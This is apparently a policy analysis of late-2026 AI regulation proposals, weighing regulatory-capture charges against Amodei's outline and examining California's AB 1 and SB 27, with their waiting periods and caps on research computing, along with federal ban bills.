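David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) also suggested that the companies might want rules that would "cement their market position and block new competitors". Writing from the left, Noah (2026, *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*) criticized President Trump for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

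Wei and colleagues use "capture" to mean a policy outcome against the public interest. Amodei's outline is so far only a proposal, so it is not yet capture. Whether it could lead to capture depends partly on which of its duties would be harder for smaller competitors than for Anthropic.

Small startups would be exempt. Amodei's June 2026 framework set a threshold of 10^25 operations of training, together with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to BestHub, a technology site. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the burden. For example, a startup may have to prepare early for rules it expects to face later, which is a real burden but far smaller than having evaluators in the office.

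The charge is more plausible for companies just above the threshold. If assessments, audits and evaluators cost any covered developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. Anthropic also has evaluators and a large safety staff already, while a newer competitor would have to find both.

The waiting period would have the opposite effect because it would apply only to a model *significantly more capable* than those before it. A leading company would have to set its best new model aside for up to three months, while a company catching up might not have to wait at all. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase much of the leader's advantage.

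The capability thresholds would favor companies with strong safety teams, probably including Anthropic. But the rule is meant to reward investment in safety, so this advantage alone does not make it contrary to the public interest. Anthropic would benefit more clearly from the tighter export controls on China that Amodei wants alongside the law, because they would hold back foreign competitors without burdening Anthropic. He defends the controls on national security grounds, and it is hard for outsiders to separate that motive from commercial interest.

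Sacks's charge is therefore somewhat persuasive about the fixed costs and the export controls, but very little about the waiting period, the most unusual part of the plan. A legislature could reduce the fixed costs for companies just above the threshold by funding the evaluators with a fee based on revenue.

Amodei's proposals also met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. In October, Curi (2026) had reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders.

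### Two voluntary routes

On September 29, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had adopted.

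The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. None of these deadlines requires a company to slow down, which may be why Nvidia could agree to them.

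The sponsors of the state laws, Senator Wiener of California, Assembly member Bores of New York and Representative Didech of Illinois, proposed a different voluntary agreement. They asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which outside bodies would verify. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, their call came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls "critical". The sponsors said the agreement would not replace legislation, but they wanted companies to act immediately while governments caught up.

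Wiener argued in 2025 that companies could abandon voluntary promises under pressure to make a profit. A verified agreement would partly address that concern, because outsiders would notice if a company broke it. But no court could fine the company unless the agreement was a binding contract.

Such an agreement could also run into antitrust law, which generally prevents competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can honestly cite this problem when it prefers a statute to an agreement, but that is a poor reason to put off the parts it could do alone, such as publishing how much of its computing power goes to research.

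### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

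The magazine Reason objected to the bill's reach in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Any law against a technology that does not exist yet has to describe it by its abilities, and current models may already have some of them. If the list of precursors included the ability to improve AI software, for example, it could cover models that companies already sell. But a list of only those abilities that no model has might leave developers unaware they had broken the law until it was too late.

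This is a provision objection, since the sponsors could narrow the list or let the new department revise it. Neither change would satisfy someone who opposes any ban. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Redefining a precursor would not answer that objection to the bill's pause.

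In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a similar plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A temporary ban is closer to Amodei's position than a permanent ban is, but a developer that wanted only a 90-day wait could still oppose it.

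### California's December bills

California legislators introduced several AI safety bills on December 7, the first day of the new session. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project are sponsoring two of them. Another, SB 11, would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

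Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill would lower the training threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

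Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further by limiting the pace of research. Its strictest rules cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support it and have advised one of its sponsors. From April 1, 2027, the bill would impose two limits.

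The first is a cap on the share of its computing power a developer can use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a waiting period before a developer could use a new model to automate research on better models. During the wait, the developer could still train, test and sell the model and use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

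From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' abilities and how they divide their computing power, along with staff surveys about how much AI speeds up their work. Independent verification of the reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The Attorney General could seek daily fines of $1 million per violation or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill also leaves that percentage blank.

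#### How the waiting period would work

Suppose the legislature chose a 60-day wait and a developer finished a model on June 1. The developer could use it for AI research from July 31. If the developer changed the model's weights on July 20, the 60 days would restart, and it could not use the new version for that research until September 18. It could presumably still use an unchanged copy of the June version from July 31.

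SB 27's wait is broader than the one Anthropic has adopted. It would apply to any model above the training threshold, even one weaker than a competitor's, so a company trying to catch up would also have to wait. This would remove the advantage that such a company would have under Amodei's outline.

Lifland and colleagues are most worried about models that used fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts from both limits. They argue that because training methods improve so quickly, a new model just under the threshold could be better at research than an older, larger one that had completed its wait. The developer could then use the smaller model and barely slow down. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

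They also point out that startups could use a large developer's new model for research without waiting. That weakens the charge of regulatory capture against SB 27, since a small company could use a new Anthropic model for research before Anthropic itself could. But if the startup's discoveries reached the large developer, the wait would achieve less.

#### Who the computing cap would hurt

The cap raises a better question about competition than Amodei's five principles do. If the legislature set it at 50%, a company that uses half its computing power to serve customers would not have to change anything. A newer company with few customers might use 80% for research, and would have to cut that by more than a third. The first company could also expand its research whenever it bought more computing power for its customers.

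A cap on a developer's total research computing would avoid this problem, but it would restrict the largest developers most and would need frequent revision as chips improved. Measurement is another weakness. According to Lifland and colleagues, each developer could choose its own method of counting operations, and those with a wider mix of chips would have more room to understate their research.

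Mowshowitz expected opponents to call the two California bills regulatory capture, and replied that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is true compared with companies the bills do not cover, but less clearly true compared with a smaller developer above the $1 billion threshold.

### What the leaders asked for and what the bills require

| Measure | What company leaders had backed | What the bills would require |
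|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before internal use | Amodei wants it in law | AB 1 requires it |
| Evaluators inside the company | Amodei wants them in law; Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the September plan that included them | AB 1 has the state assign them |
| Power to stop training or release | Amodei wants it in law | AB 1 gives it to a state office in emergencies |
| Wait before a model helps build the next | Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days in law; Anthropic waits 14 | SB 27 requires it, length blank |
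| Cap on computing power for research | Not among Amodei's five principles | SB 27 requires it, percentage blank |
| Monthly reports on the use of computing power | Not among Amodei's five principles | SB 27 requires them |
| Pause or ban | Amodei opposes a pause | SB 11 and the Sanders and Casar bill |

Amodei's outline and AB 1 are so similar that Anthropic would need a specific reason to oppose the bill. It could object to a provision, for example by arguing that developers should choose their evaluators from an approved list. But it could not easily argue that California should leave the matter to Congress, because it has said that states should be free to go further in most areas.

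OpenAI's position is harder to predict. Around the beginning of December, its leaders said developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That principle supports much of AB 1. But in July, Chris Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and wanted federal experts to do the technical reviews. If OpenAI still holds that view, it may accept AB 1's duties but object to California imposing them. Mowshowitz thinks this argument is no longer credible, given how little time may be left to act.

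Some employees have already commented on the bills, speaking for themselves. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both based on what he had heard about them. A colleague who posts as Roon liked AB 1 but worried about the cap in SB 27. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped that Google would support them. His wording suggests that he knew of no endorsement from Google at the time.

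Microsoft's position is public but general. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote that governments would have to decide in 2027 how far AI development can safely go and put that limit into law. Newsweek reported that the company also published a paper calling for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on automated AI research. A company could agree with all of that and still oppose a particular cap or waiting period.

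Early endorsements of SB 27 are less informative than they appear because the bill leaves its percentage cap and the length of its waiting period blank. A developer could support the bill now and later lobby for a 14-day wait and a cap too high to change anything. Those two numbers alone would remove most of the bill's effect. Legislators could ask each company now what percentage and how many days it would accept.

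Lawmakers have little time to settle the numbers before SB 27's first deadline. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on January 4, which is less than three months before the limits would start. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign or veto the bills. Congress could also override parts of them if it passed a preemption law like the one House members drafted in June.
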